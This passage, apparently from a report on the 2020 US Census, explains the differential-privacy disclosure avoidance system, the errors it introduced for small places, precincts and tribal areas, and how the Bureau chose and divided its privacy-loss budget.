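Abowd and colleagues measured the remaining bias in demonstration data, which are 2010 census data rerun through the new system:

| True population of the block | Number of blocks | Average size of the error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191,175 | 2.7 | +2 |
| 1 to 9 | 1,823,665 | 3.3 | +1 |
| 10 to 99 | 3,666,266 | 4.8 | 0 |
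| 100 to 999 | 707,291 | 9.2 | −5 |
| 1,000 or more | 9,805 | 27.1 | −26 |

The blocks in the first row, which had homes but no residents, gained about 525,000 people in total. The problem didn't spread further because the housing counts were exact, so the algorithm put nobody on the 4.7 million blocks with neither homes nor occupied group quarters. The bias also had little effect on large areas. County totals were wrong by less than two people on average.

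A better algorithm could have reduced the bias but probably not removed it. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2021) prove in *An Uncertainty Principle is a Price of Privacy-Preserving Microdata* that any differentially private method that produces person-level records must accept extra error on some data. Under the original definition of differential privacy, if the total for an area with d smaller parts is as accurate as ordinary noise would allow, the squared error for some part can grow with (log d)². If every part is that accurate, the squared error for the total can grow with d². The extra error is somewhat smaller under the Bureau's variant, and a method that may publish negative counts avoids it. The hardest data have a few positive counts among many zeros, as census tables generally do.

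*Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) agrees that some bias is unavoidable once an agency rules out negative counts, but argues that the amount depends on the design. In 1,000 runs of its method on county populations, no county had a negative count, so none needed correcting. But counties are an easy case, since even a small one has far too many residents for the noise to push its count below zero.

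At first, the Bureau's algorithm fitted all the measurements for an area together, and the thousands of near-empty cells pulled the area's total population off target. The engineers changed it to fit and lock the total first at most levels, then fill in the details. They also found that increasing the privacy-loss budget made the results worse over part of its range. The solver was returning 0.999 for many cells that should have been 1, and the rounding step could put each cell close to its target while getting their sum badly wrong. They fixed this by making the rounding step keep sums on target too.

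### Areas outside the hierarchy

Many of the areas people care about are not in the six-level hierarchy. A town may include parts of several tracts, and a tribal area may cross county and state lines. The Navajo Nation, the largest tribal area, covers parts of many counties in New Mexico, Arizona and Utah. Calculating the population of such an area means adding and subtracting pieces that are in the hierarchy, each with its own noise.

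Cumings-Menon and colleagues measure the problem by the smallest number of pieces needed. A town that is one tract minus two blocks needs three. A town of 40 blocks scattered across several tracts might need 40. If every piece has independent noise of the same size, the noise in that town's count has a standard deviation more than six times that of a single piece. Counts for two places with equal populations could therefore differ greatly in accuracy because of where the Bureau had drawn tract boundaries.

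The Bureau responded by changing the hierarchy inside the algorithm. It split each of the 37 states with tribal areas into two branches, one for all the tribal land and one for the rest, and divided counties and tracts to match. Each state's tribal areas together now had their own measurement near the top of the hierarchy. The state's total stayed exact, but its division between the two branches became noisy.

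The Bureau also regrouped blocks into 409,548 custom block groups, instead of the 239,780 official ones, so that towns and other local governments could be assembled from fewer pieces. The custom groups separated prisons, dormitories and similar places from the housing around them. Where an area contained only one area at the next level down, the Bureau merged the two and pooled their budgets, because measuring the same people twice would have been wasteful.

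Counts for voting districts were harder to improve because states draw the districts after the data come out. The Bureau could improve only the figures for the towns, counties and other areas that the districts would divide.

The Bureau still publishes figures for the official block groups, but these changes made them less accurate because many block groups now had to be assembled from pieces. In the demonstration data, the total populations of official block groups were off by an average of 16 people, while those of the much larger tracts were off by about 2. Cumings-Menon and colleagues prove that the redesigned hierarchy gives the same privacy guarantee for the same budget, so their proof could not be used to decide whether towns and tribal areas or official block groups should get the more accurate figures.

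### People without occupied homes

The algorithm processed people and homes almost entirely separately. It required at least one resident in each occupied group quarters, and it did not allow more heads of household than housing units. No other rule made the counts of people and homes agree. The output could show a block with 14 people living in households and no occupied homes, or with several occupied homes and no people. The constraints that Abowd and colleagues list also do not require an adult on a block with children.

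At the final settings, the noise added to a block's count of occupied homes had a standard deviation of about 11, which is large for a small block. On a block with eight homes, seven of them occupied, the noisy count could easily come out below zero. The algorithm had the exact total of eight homes, so it had to choose a number of occupied homes from zero to eight, but it did not check that number against the residents it had placed on the block.

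Abowd and colleagues say they kept the tables separate on purpose. The sensitivity of a count of residents is 1, but for questions about who lives together it rises to the size of the largest household the census allows, so the same budget would give much noisier answers. They warned users that dividing residents by occupied homes gives a useful average household size in well-populated areas but an unreliable one in sparse areas. The Bureau planned separate tables for household size, produced by algorithms that did not have to create person-level records.

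Before publication, Bureau staff compared the finished file with the confidential data to look for surprising errors. Strict differential privacy does not allow this check, because a decision to reject the file would depend on the confidential answers. The staff flagged no surprising errors, and the Bureau published the redistricting data on August 12, 2021.

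## Which places and groups lost accuracy

Unlike swapping, the 2020 system added noise to the total populations of blocks, towns and counties. The error was tiny for a congressional district, but it could be large for a small town, a reservation or a racial group with few local members. But many of the most alarming figures in the dispute came from test versions of the system, and the Bureau changed the settings before it released the real data.

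### What researchers could compare

Outsiders can't measure the errors in the 2020 counts directly, because the original counts are confidential. Instead, they compare demonstration data with the originally published 2010 tables. The Census Bureau released the first set of demonstration data in October 2019 and three more in 2020, all with a small privacy-loss budget and therefore a lot of noise. In April 2021 it released two sets, with epsilons of 4.5 and 12.2. According to the Bureau's *Production Settings Demonstration Data Released with Today’s Redistricting Data* (2021), the last set for the redistricting data came out on the same day as the real data. It had an epsilon of 19.61 and revised post-processing. In April 2023 the Bureau published a new run at the final settings, along with the noisy measurements used to produce it.

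The comparison gives the exact error for total populations, because swapping never changed them. It is less informative for race, because both sets of figures contain deliberate errors and a gap between them could come from either.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* gets around this problem with the noisy measurements, whose errors average zero and have a known variance, σ². The method takes the adjusted counts from one run of the algorithm and the noisy counts from the other, so that the two sets of random errors are independent. Then

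mean squared error ≈ average of [(adjusted count − noisy count)² − σ²].

Subtracting σ² removes the part of the gap that comes from the noisy measurements and leaves the error in the adjusted counts. The same formula works for the swapped counts.

By this measure, swapping and the new system produced errors of about the same size in counts by race, from blocks up to whole towns. The estimates are rough. A squared error can't be negative, but the estimate was negative for 4 of the 40 combinations of group and area under the new system and for 3 of the 40 under swapping. In the largest towns and cities, swapping tended to overstate the number of White residents and understate the numbers of Hispanic, Black and Asian residents, and the new system had a smaller average bias.

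Other comparisons reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) rebuilt the Bureau's secret swapping method from its publications, court documents and interviews with staff. It found that swapping and differential privacy could bias a statistic in different directions even when their errors were similar in size. *The Impact of De-Identification on Single-Year-of-Age Counts in the U.S. Census* (2023) found that the two methods had similar effects on the usefulness of age data. Christ, Radway and Bellovin examined the effect on minority groups in 2022, but used simulated data, not the Bureau's own output.

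Swapping had been altering census tables since 1990, so people who used small-area counts by race did not clearly lose accuracy in 2020. The clear loss was in counts of the total and adult populations, which had previously been exact.

### Small places and small groups

At the final settings, block populations were wrong by 4.9 people on average, and the median inhabited block had only 23 people. The count of one racial group on a block was typically wrong by about 3 people, which can be more than the number of people in the group.

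Health researchers worried about the same problem in larger areas. A death rate is deaths divided by population, and the deaths come from separate records, so census noise changes only the population figure. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery used the first demonstration data to recalculate 2010 county death rates by race, and compared the effects in urban and rural counties. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* gives two examples of what noise could do. In McCulloch County, Texas, the death rate for Black residents was 24 percent lower with the original counts than with the noisy ones, which implies that noise had removed about a quarter of the county's Black residents from the count. In Clarke County, Virginia, the rate for Hispanic residents was 21 percent higher with the original counts, so noise had added about a fifth to their number.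 The rates for White residents changed by 0.3 percent or less. Noise alone could therefore have made a racial gap in health appear to widen or narrow.

A later study of COVID-19 death rates, based on the second demonstration data, also found larger errors for groups other than White residents. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* notes that the COVID-19 study measured only the size of the errors, so its results don't show whether the rates for those groups were too high or too low.

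Under the final settings, which these percentages do not describe, the average county's population was off by less than two people. That average understates the effect on small groups. If a county has 40 Black residents, an error of two people changes their calculated death rate by about 5 percent.

### Racially mixed precincts

Mapmakers usually build electoral districts from voting precincts. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, found that noise changed the average precinct's population count by 33 people at an epsilon of 4.5 and by 18 people, or about 1 percent, at 12.2. In a statistical model they fitted to precincts in eight states, precincts with a mix of White and other residents tended to lose people, while precincts where nearly everyone belonged to one group did better. Moderately Democratic precincts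 also lost people, and precincts with high turnout gained some. The average shifts were roughly 5 to 15 people per precinct, and the model explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation.

Kenny and colleagues suspected that one cause was the Bureau's accuracy target, which applied to the largest racial group in each area. In a mixed precinct, that group may be only slightly larger than the others, so the target covers a smaller share of residents.

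The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* describes the steps the Bureau took after data users complained about biases in the April 2021 data. The steps worked for census tracts, where a later evaluation found no relationship between racial makeup and error. In precincts, the relationship remained at about half its earlier size. Areas outside the Bureau's hierarchy that were 30 to 70 percent non-White lost 1 to 3 people on average, which is a real but small bias given that the median precinct had 1,215 residents.

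Precinct errors also tended to repeat. When the Bureau ran the final algorithm twice on the same census, the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.60 for precincts and about zero for tracts. A precinct that lost residents in one run probably lost them in the other too. Although the noise was random, a precinct's boundaries and who lived there partly determined whether it gained or lost residents.

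### Districts and decisions with a cutoff

A congressional district contains hundreds of precincts, and most of their errors cancel. Kenny and colleagues measured the errors in existing congressional districts under three versions of the data. The table gives the largest error, in people, for any district in the state:

| State | Epsilon 4.5 | Epsilon 12.2 | Epsilon 19.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 3,996 | 2,164 | 122 |
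| Washington | 3,128 | 2,099 | 200 |
| North Carolina | 1,659 | 680 | 319 |
| Alabama | 865 | 483 | 163 |
| Utah | 1,303 | 363 | 42 |

Even the largest final error, 319 people, is less than a twentieth of 1 percent of a district.

*Census TopDown* had already given mapmakers some reassurance. Cohen, Duchin and their coauthors ran the Bureau's algorithm on reconstructed 2010 records for Texas, 16 times for each of 20 ways of setting and dividing the privacy budget. They gave the levels below the nation a combined epsilon of 0.25 to 2, far stricter than the final setting. They divided Dallas County into 4 districts of about 600,000 people and then into 175 of about 13,500. At an epsilon of 1, the population counts for the small districts were typically off by a few hundred people at most, about 1 or 2 percent. A compact district has many whole tracts in its interior, so only the fragments along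 its edge add much error. Errors in neighboring tracts cancelled less than simple theory predicted, because post-processing tended to push them in the same direction.

The same study tested whether noise would hide racially polarized voting, which plaintiffs must prove in many voting rights cases. To detect it, analysts plot each precinct's Hispanic share, for example, against a candidate's vote share and fit a line. A steep line suggests that Hispanic and other voters prefer different candidates. Noise flattened the line when every precinct counted equally, since an error of a few residents can greatly change the recorded makeup of a tiny precinct. When the researchers weighted precincts by votes cast or left out the tiny ones, the effect almost vanished. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions for nine localities in Texas and Arizona. According to the University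 of Chicago's *Differential Privacy and Redistricting*, the group also advised Arizona's redistricting commission that the effect would be minimal in both large Pima County and small Navajo County.

Kenny and colleagues reached gloomier conclusions partly because they used a stricter test. They generated 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts using the data at an epsilon of 12.2, and required every district to be within 0.1 percent of equal population, or about 700 people. When they measured the same maps with the original 2010 counts, 9,915 broke the limit. Even a small error can push a district past the limit, and a map fails if any one of its 18 districts does so.

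They did not repeat the Pennsylvania test at the final settings, where the errors were far smaller, but they did repeat a test on the Louisiana State Senate. Most maps drawn to a 5 percent limit now passed, but maps drawn to much tighter limits still often failed. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) estimates that about 5 percent of Louisiana senate plans would exceed the legal limit. A mapmaker can avoid most such failures by aiming a little below the limit.

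That doesn't help the more than half of states that make their congressional districts equal in population to within one person. Noise makes that precision meaningless, but *Census TopDown* argues that the census was never accurate enough to justify it.

Some results did not improve with the larger budget. A federal court had found that school board elections in New York's East Ramapo school district violated the Voting Rights Act. An expert in the case had estimated each voter's race from their name and the racial makeup of their block. Kenny and colleagues repeated this estimation for 58,253 voters and simulated 10,000 maps. Among the maps that had two wards with a Black or Hispanic majority according to the original 2010 data, 42 percent still appeared to have two at an epsilon of 12.2. At 19.61, only 20 percent did, and 66 percent appeared to have none.

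A likely reason is that the Bureau's last changes made the data more accurate for larger areas but less accurate for blocks, and this method uses block data. The result comes from one school district, with one run of noise at each setting, and the 2010 race data used as the standard had been altered by swapping. Across North Carolina, the same method of predicting race from surnames and addresses lost little accuracy. It misclassified 15.1 percent of voters with the original data and 15.5 percent with the final noisy data.

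Kenny and colleagues also reported that the political or racial makeup of some simulated districts in Pennsylvania and South Carolina still shifted by several percentage points at the final settings. Missing residents can't directly explain a shift that large in Pennsylvania, where no existing congressional district's count was off by more than 122 people. More likely, small changes in precinct counts led the simulation software to draw different maps.

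The federal Title I program also has a cutoff. It gives money only to school districts with enough poor children. Sojourner and Van Riper, in *Child poverty by local school district*, compared early demonstration data with the original 2010 counts and found that a district's number of poor children differed by 8.6 percent on average.

Steed's *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* compares the errors already in poverty estimates with the noise added for privacy. The existing errors misdirected much more money than the noise did, and they particularly hurt marginalized groups. The noise in this study came from a possible differentially private method, not the one the Bureau used. Cui, Gong and colleagues' *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”* objects that the study measured the existing error with a poor estimator and an inconsistent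 probability model, which makes the size of the gap less certain. Steed also found that better funding rules could reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error.

### American Indian and Alaska Native areas

Tribal areas had nearly every feature that makes noise harmful. Most are small, many cross boundaries in the Bureau's geographic hierarchy, and several federal programs use their census counts to allocate funding. In 2010, about 53 percent of federal reservations and 78 percent of Alaska Native village areas had 500 or fewer residents who listed American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race.

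The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), which represents tribal nations, wrote to the Bureau in July 2019 to ask for consultation, before any demonstration data existed. NCAI's *Research Recommendations* lists that letter along with a resolution, a second letter and a consultation webinar from the same year.

The tribes had good reason to object to the first demonstration data. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020) describes two analyses. Randall Akee of the University of California, Los Angeles, found that nearly every reservation with fewer than 5,000 Native residents lost some of them in the data. In Arizona the losses reached 50 percent, and only the Hopi gained. Norman DeWeaver, a consultant, found a median difference of 52 percent for reservations with fewer than 500 Native residents, compared with 4 percent for larger ones. For Alaska villages, the figures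 were 9 percent and 3 percent. On 12 reservations in Washington State, the number of children eligible by age for childcare programs fell by half.

Matthew Berman of the University of Alaska Anchorage suggested that the errors tended to understate villages' Native populations because a village's Native population cannot exceed its total population. If 90 percent of the residents are Native, noise can lower that figure much further than it can raise it. Some abandoned villages still have homes because people use them as seasonal fishing camps. There the algorithm erred in the opposite direction, adding 10 or 20 people where everyone knew nobody lived.

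Akee wanted the Bureau to discuss the choice of epsilon with tribal governments. Members of small tribes had more privacy to lose than most people, but they might still prefer accurate counts.

The problem remained more than a year later. In a March 2021 letter, NCAI (2021) told the Bureau that the latest demonstration data showed no Native-only population for more than 20 tribal nations that had one, and reduced that population for every tribal nation in Montana. NCAI asked for another consultation before the Bureau finalized the settings that June. It also asked how the noise would affect federal funding, since only five agencies had answered the Bureau's questions about their formulas.

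NCAI's *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021) then examined the total populations of 617 tribal areas in the April 2021 data:

| Change from the original 2010 counts | Epsilon 4.5 | Epsilon 12.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that lost all their residents | 3 | 2 |
| Areas that lost 10 percent or more | 41 | 18 |
| Largest loss in one area | 1,107 | 242 |
| Total losses | 10,455 | 4,780 |
| Total gains | 8,011 | 3,685 |

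The larger budget more than halved the losses, but it did not resolve NCAI's complaint about priorities. The Bureau's accuracy target applied only to areas with at least 500 people, and 353 of the 617 tribal areas had fewer. Tribal leaders had asked for exact counts for each area. The Bureau refused, and in November 2020 it also decided not to keep the combined population of each state's tribal areas exact.

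The Census Bureau did make other changes that helped, including a separate branch for tribal land in the algorithm's hierarchy and the final increase in the privacy-loss budget. Gregg, Trostle and Liebler (2023), in *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data*, measured the result using the April 2023 data. They found that population counts no longer tended to be too low, except in areas with 11 to 50 residents. But some of the smallest areas still had total populations 25 percent too low or about 20 percent too high, and some with 500 to 1,000 residents were off by 8 to 13 percent.

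Counts of Native residents varied more, from 38 percent below the original figure to 20 percent above it. Swapping had also altered the original figures, so not all of that difference is error from the new system. Gregg and colleagues also left out areas with ten or fewer Native residents. Even so, the largest loss they report is smaller than the median difference DeWeaver found for small reservations in 2019.

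Tribes also lost detail. In 2010, the Bureau published a full set of tables for any tribe with at least 100 members in an area. For 2020 it raised the thresholds, partly to limit the noise in the tables it published. In 2010, 394 people gave their tribe as the Prairie Island Indian Community, and the Bureau published their ages in 104 categories for each sex. Under the new rules, a group that size gets only a total count. Gregg and colleagues calculated that the new rules would have left only a total for more than 80 percent of the tribal groups with data for particular tribal areas in 2010. But many groups with fewer than 100 people now get a total for the first time.

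The Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023) describes the Bureau's margin-of-error targets for these tables. In the trial version of the tables, the margin of error for a tribe's population in a tribal area was 11 people. A published count of 1,100 meant the Bureau had very probably counted between 1,089 and 1,111. Tribal planners who use these tables get less detail than before, but they know the margin of error.

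### Noise beside the undercount

The census had serious errors before the Census Bureau added noise. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census missed 5.6 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations, compared with 4.9 percent in 2010, a difference that was not statistically significant. NCAI's *Back to The Forefront* says the result confirmed its worst fears. For reservations as a whole, the undercount reduced accuracy far more than the noise, whose gains and losses mostly canceled out at the final settings.

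The Bureau has also estimated errors for blocks. Missed people and mistaken additions put the average block's count off by about 5.5 people, and problems such as recording a home in the wrong place added an error of about 1.5. The noise error of 4.9 is slightly smaller than the first of these, but it comes on top of both. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* estimates that noise increased the variance of block counts by about 75 percent:

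1.5² + 5.5² ≈ 32.5, and 32.5 + 4.9² ≈ 56.5.

This calculation is rough because it treats average errors as standard deviations. The average also doesn't reflect the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, noise was the main source of error. It moved the count by 3.3 people, while the Bureau put the error from missed and mistakenly added people at only 0.4.

Noise can distort funding even where the undercount is larger. Suppose a program divides a fixed sum among reservations by population. If the census misses 5 percent of the people on every reservation, each one still gets the right share. If noise adds 10 percent to one small reservation's count and takes 10 percent from its neighbor's, the first gets money that should have gone to the second. The actual undercount varies from place to place, so it distorts shares too, but noise adds another distortion. *NAC Recommendations*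 (2021), from the Census Bureau's National Advisory Committee, warns that losing even a few people from the count can significantly affect a community when governments use it to allocate money.

Planners also care about change over time. If a reservation of 600 people appears to have shrunk by 10 percent since 2010, its housing office needs to know whether families left. Gregg and colleagues point out that noise alone could produce a drop of that size.

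People in small communities can often spot these errors. Berman warned at the National Academies workshop that residents who know their village's population might reject a plainly wrong census figure and pay for their own survey. Villages that couldn't afford a survey would have to use the Bureau's number.

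## How the privacy parameters were chosen

The Census Bureau more than tripled its published epsilon, from 6 in the first demonstration data to 19.61 in the real redistricting data. It decided how accurate the redistricting data had to be and searched for the smallest privacy-loss budget that would achieve it, rather than starting from a limit on how much privacy people could lose. When users complained about the result, the Bureau raised the total budget and divided it differently, leaving census blocks with less than before.

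### From 6 to 19.61

| Data | Total epsilon | People | Housing | Total rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 6 | 4 | 2 | not used |
| September and November 2020 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1885 |
| April 2021, smaller budget | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1885 |
| April 2021, larger budget | 12.2 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 1.095 |
| Final redistricting data | 19.61 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 2.63 |

The October 2019 figures come from the Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), and Abowd and colleagues report the same split for May 2020. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the 12.2 figure. However, it also puts housing at 0.5 in all four earlier versions, which contradicts the memorandum. The Census Bureau (2021) announced the final figures on June 9, 2021.

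The epsilons in the table don't all measure the same thing. The first two versions used the original definition of differential privacy. The later ones used a looser definition with a second number, delta (δ), which allows a small departure from the limit:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The Bureau set delta at one in 10 billion. It kept its accounts in rho and converted the result to epsilon for the public. A simple conversion is

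ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)),

which turns a rho of 2.63 into an epsilon of about 18.2. The Bureau's code used a tighter formula that gives 17.44, as Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, found when they reran the numbers. The published 19.61 is higher because the Bureau converted the budgets for people and housing separately, rounded them and added them up. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that adding the rhos first is more accurate, and say they added epsilons to make comparison with earlier versions easier. The headline number therefore made the guarantee look weaker than the Bureau's own accounts showed.

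Rho is the better guide to the noise. It was 2.4 times as large in the final budget as in the larger April one, so a count that kept the same share of the budget had about a third less noise.

Neither number determines how accurate the published tables are. The October 2019 and May 2020 versions had the same epsilon and covered the same planned tables, but the average error in counties with fewer than 1,000 people fell from 28.5 percent to 2.7 percent, according to the Census Bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The Bureau attributed the drop to better post-processing.

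The epsilon of 19.61 also covers only the redistricting data. The Census Bureau set separate parameters for its next major release, a larger set of tables on people and housing. An August 2022 trial version of those tables had an epsilon of 21.97 for people and 29.92 for housing, according to the California Department of Finance's *Differential Privacy and Census Data*.

### The committee and its accuracy target

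The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose the privacy parameters. According to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, the committee consisted solely of senior career executives, so no elected official or political appointee had a vote. The 2019 memorandum gives the Bureau's goal as the lowest epsilon "that will support the legitimate needs of our users." The committee therefore had to decide which needs were legitimate and how much accuracy each one required.

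The Census Bureau considered redistricting first, using sample cases from the Department of Justice, which enforces the Voting Rights Act, to set an accuracy target. In any area with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of the share the census had counted, at least 95 percent of the time. The Bureau's *Meeting Redistricting Data Requirements* explains that staff tested the system on areas similar in size and makeup to voting districts, such as block groups and unincorporated communities, because the actual districts did not exist yet.

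Five percentage points is a large error in a small town. If 260 of a town's 500 residents are Hispanic, their share is 52 percent, and any published figure from 47 to 57 percent meets the target. The table could therefore show a real majority as less than half the town and still meet the target. Abowd and colleagues report much smaller errors in the plans they checked, where districts near the 50 percent line changed by only a few people.

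To find a budget, staff ran the system more than 600 times on 2010 data between December 2020 and April 2021. They couldn't tune it on the 2020 answers, because the settings would then have revealed something about those answers. They first took one level of geography at a time, gave the others an unlimited budget, and searched for the smallest budget that met the target. They then combined the levels from the nation down, raising the budgets in proportion whenever the results fell short. The search ended at a rho of 1.095, which the Bureau published as an epsilon of 12.2.

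The search thus started from an accuracy target and produced epsilon. With a tolerance of 3 points or a cut-off of 200 people, the same procedure would have produced a larger epsilon. Abowd and colleagues write that they found very little guidance in the scientific or policy literature on how to trade one kind of accuracy against another.

The April data met the target in 99.52 percent of places with 500 to 549 people. The Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data*, which compared the April data with the published 2010 tables, reports that block groups did not reach the 95 percent standard until 550 to 599 people. At the final settings, block groups reached it at 450 to 499 people and places at 200 to 249.

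The Census Bureau gave users a month to comment on the April data. They wanted more accurate population counts for towns, tracts and tribal areas, and more accurate figures on race, ethnicity and vacant homes. The committee raised the privacy budget and allocated most of the increase to total population and to race by ethnicity, for block groups and larger areas. Some users asked for nearly perfect block counts, but the Bureau refused, saying that such accuracy would make effective privacy protection impossible.

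### Who got the budget

Two of the Bureau's main uses for the data required accuracy in different counts. Redistricting needs accurate counts for blocks and block groups, with detail on race. The annual population estimates need accurate counts for tracts and counties, with more detail on age than on race. Allocating more of the privacy-loss budget to one use left less for the other, unless the Bureau raised the total.

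The published settings show how the committee divided the budget for people:

| Level | April 2021 share | Final share | April 2021 rho | Final rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| States | 15% | 35% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Counties | 8% | 11% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tracts | 5% | 17% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block groups | 17% | 31% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Blocks | 51% | 4% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Between the April settings and the final ones, the privacy budget for blocks fell by about 80 percent, even though the overall epsilon rose from 12.2 to 19.61. Readers who saw only the overall figure could reasonably have expected more accurate data. The standard deviation of the noise in the count for each of the 2,016 types of person on a block rose from about 1.4 to 3.2. Abowd and colleagues defend the change on privacy grounds, since the block budget mainly controls how well the data hide where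 a person lives.

Tracts had the largest proportional increase, to about eight times their April budget. In April, the committee had allocated less than a thousandth of the tract budget to total population and nearly all of it to the detailed types. The final settings gave 38 percent to total population and 47 percent to race by ethnicity. The standard deviation of the noise in a tract's population, measured before post-processing, fell from about 140 people to about 2.5.

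State totals were exact and needed no budget, so nearly all of the states' large share went to dividing each state's population between tribal land and everywhere else. This division used about a third of the whole privacy budget for data on people. It was a substantial response to the tribes' complaints, but it improved accuracy most for the combined population of a state's tribal areas and less for any single small reservation.

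A mistake in 2022 showed how much the division matters. In demonstration data for the next set of tables, a configuration error reversed the order of the housing budgets, so the levels meant to get the most got the least. The Census Bureau announced the correction in *Updated 2010 Demonstration Data Metrics Reflect Correction of Inadvertent Coding Error* (2022). Reversing the order doesn't change the total, so the privacy guarantee would have been the same either way.

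### Too much noise or too little protection

Many data users thought the Bureau should not have added this noise at all. In Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house*, Steven Ruggles says that with swapping, "people are pretty damn safe." *Escalation of Commitment* (Muralidhar and Ruggles 2024) treats the Bureau's persistence with differential privacy as a case study in sticking to a decision. On this view, no epsilon was right, because the problem the noise was meant to solve hardly existed. The Bureau's results for people who differ from their neighbors are strong evidence against that claim. But users could accept that the risk was real and still object to the new system's effects on the data. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supports the aim of stronger protection but finds that the system delayed the data substantially, led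 to sizable cutbacks in what the Bureau published, and impaired the quality of some of it.

Some privacy researchers had the opposite complaint. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* that an epsilon of 1 or less is preferable in theory and that the guarantee weakens rapidly above that. At an epsilon of 10, an attacker in the worst case could learn a yes-or-no fact about someone with 99.995 percent accuracy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites the census figure of 17.14 and quotes a warning from Dwork and colleagues that reasoning about the guarantee "becomes unsound" when epsilon is large. It also raises the concern that organizations could use the term "differential privacy" to imply protection that their settings don't provide.

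Read literally, an epsilon of 17.14 provides almost no guarantee, because it lets the published tables shift an attacker's odds by a factor of e^17.14, or about 28 million. An attacker who thought the odds were a million to one against Alice having a certain characteristic could, after seeing the tables, put them at 28 to 1 in favor.

Defenders of the Bureau reply that the factor of 28 million is a worst case over all the tables at once, and that a shift anywhere near that size would almost never happen. The arithmetic supports this. If the noise follows a normal distribution, which is a close approximation, the natural logarithm of the factor averages at most 2.56, the rho for people. A typical factor is then about 13, and the chance of one above 28 million is less than one in 10 billion.

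Terada and colleagues describe the guarantee in terms of an attacker who knows everyone's record except Alice's and uses the published data to decide which of two candidate records is hers. If the attacker may raise a false alarm only 1 percent of the time, blind guessing will detect the second candidate 1 percent of the time. The advisory group JASON calculated in *Consistency and Privacy for the 2020 Census* (2022) that an epsilon of 19.61, taken by itself, would allow a detection rate of 99.9999997 percent. Terada and colleagues show that the underlying guarantee, stated in rho, caps the rate at about 70 percent, and they use a bell curve to estimate that an attacker could really achieve 49 percent. The original definition would give the same 70 percent cap with an epsilon of 4.25. At false-alarm rates of 5 and 10 percent, the equivalent epsilons are 2.94 and 3.18.

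Better accounting may lower these figures further. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (2024) proves a stronger guarantee for the 2020 census than the Bureau had established, so the Bureau could have added less noise and still provided the protection it claimed.

The 28 million figure therefore greatly overstates the danger. But a 49 percent success rate is still 49 times the rate from guessing, and an epsilon of 3 or 4 is well above the value of 1 that theorists favor.

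### Protection for a single fact

An attacker usually wants one fact about a person, not their whole record. Ghazi and colleagues suggest that an epsilon of 10 or more for the whole record might be acceptable if the epsilon for each sensitive characteristic were 1 or less. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* notes that the 2020 budgets for single characteristics are much smaller than the total. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, by researchers at the Bureau and elsewhere, explains how to derive guarantees for single characteristics from the structure of the system.

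The published settings make it possible to check. If only Alice's race is in doubt, the tables that ignore race reveal nothing about it, so only the budgets of the tables that use race count. If only her block is in doubt, and the attacker knows her block group, only the block budget counts. Adding up the relevant shares, and again treating the noise as a bell curve, gives these results for an attacker who knows everything else:

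| What the attacker wants to know | Rho | Detection rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's whole record, within her state | 2.56 | 47% |
| Her race | 1.0 | 18% |
| Whether she is Hispanic | 1.0 | 18% |
| Whether she is an adult | 0.6 | 11% |
| Which block she lives on, within her block group | 0.1 | 3% |
| Whether a family of two adults and two children is Hispanic | 11.3 | 99% |

The reply is convincing for location. A detection rate of 3 percent corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1 on the scale that Terada and colleagues use, so the data hide Alice's block nearly as well as theorists would like. Race and ethnicity have less protection, with an equivalent epsilon of about 2.9, because the committee allocated more of the privacy budget to those tables when users asked for more accurate figures.

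The last row is the weakest point in the Bureau's case. Members of a family often share a race and ethnicity, which weakens the guarantee for all of them. The noise does almost nothing to hide a family's ethnicity from an attacker who knows everybody else in the area.

Few real attackers know that much. When the Bureau ran its own attack on data protected at the final settings, it got the race and ethnicity of unusual residents right only 22 percent of the time. This result is reassuring about that attack, but the appeal of a formal guarantee was that nobody would have to assume what attackers know. At the epsilon the Bureau chose, the case for the data's safety depends partly on such assumptions and on tests.

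### A technical or a policy choice

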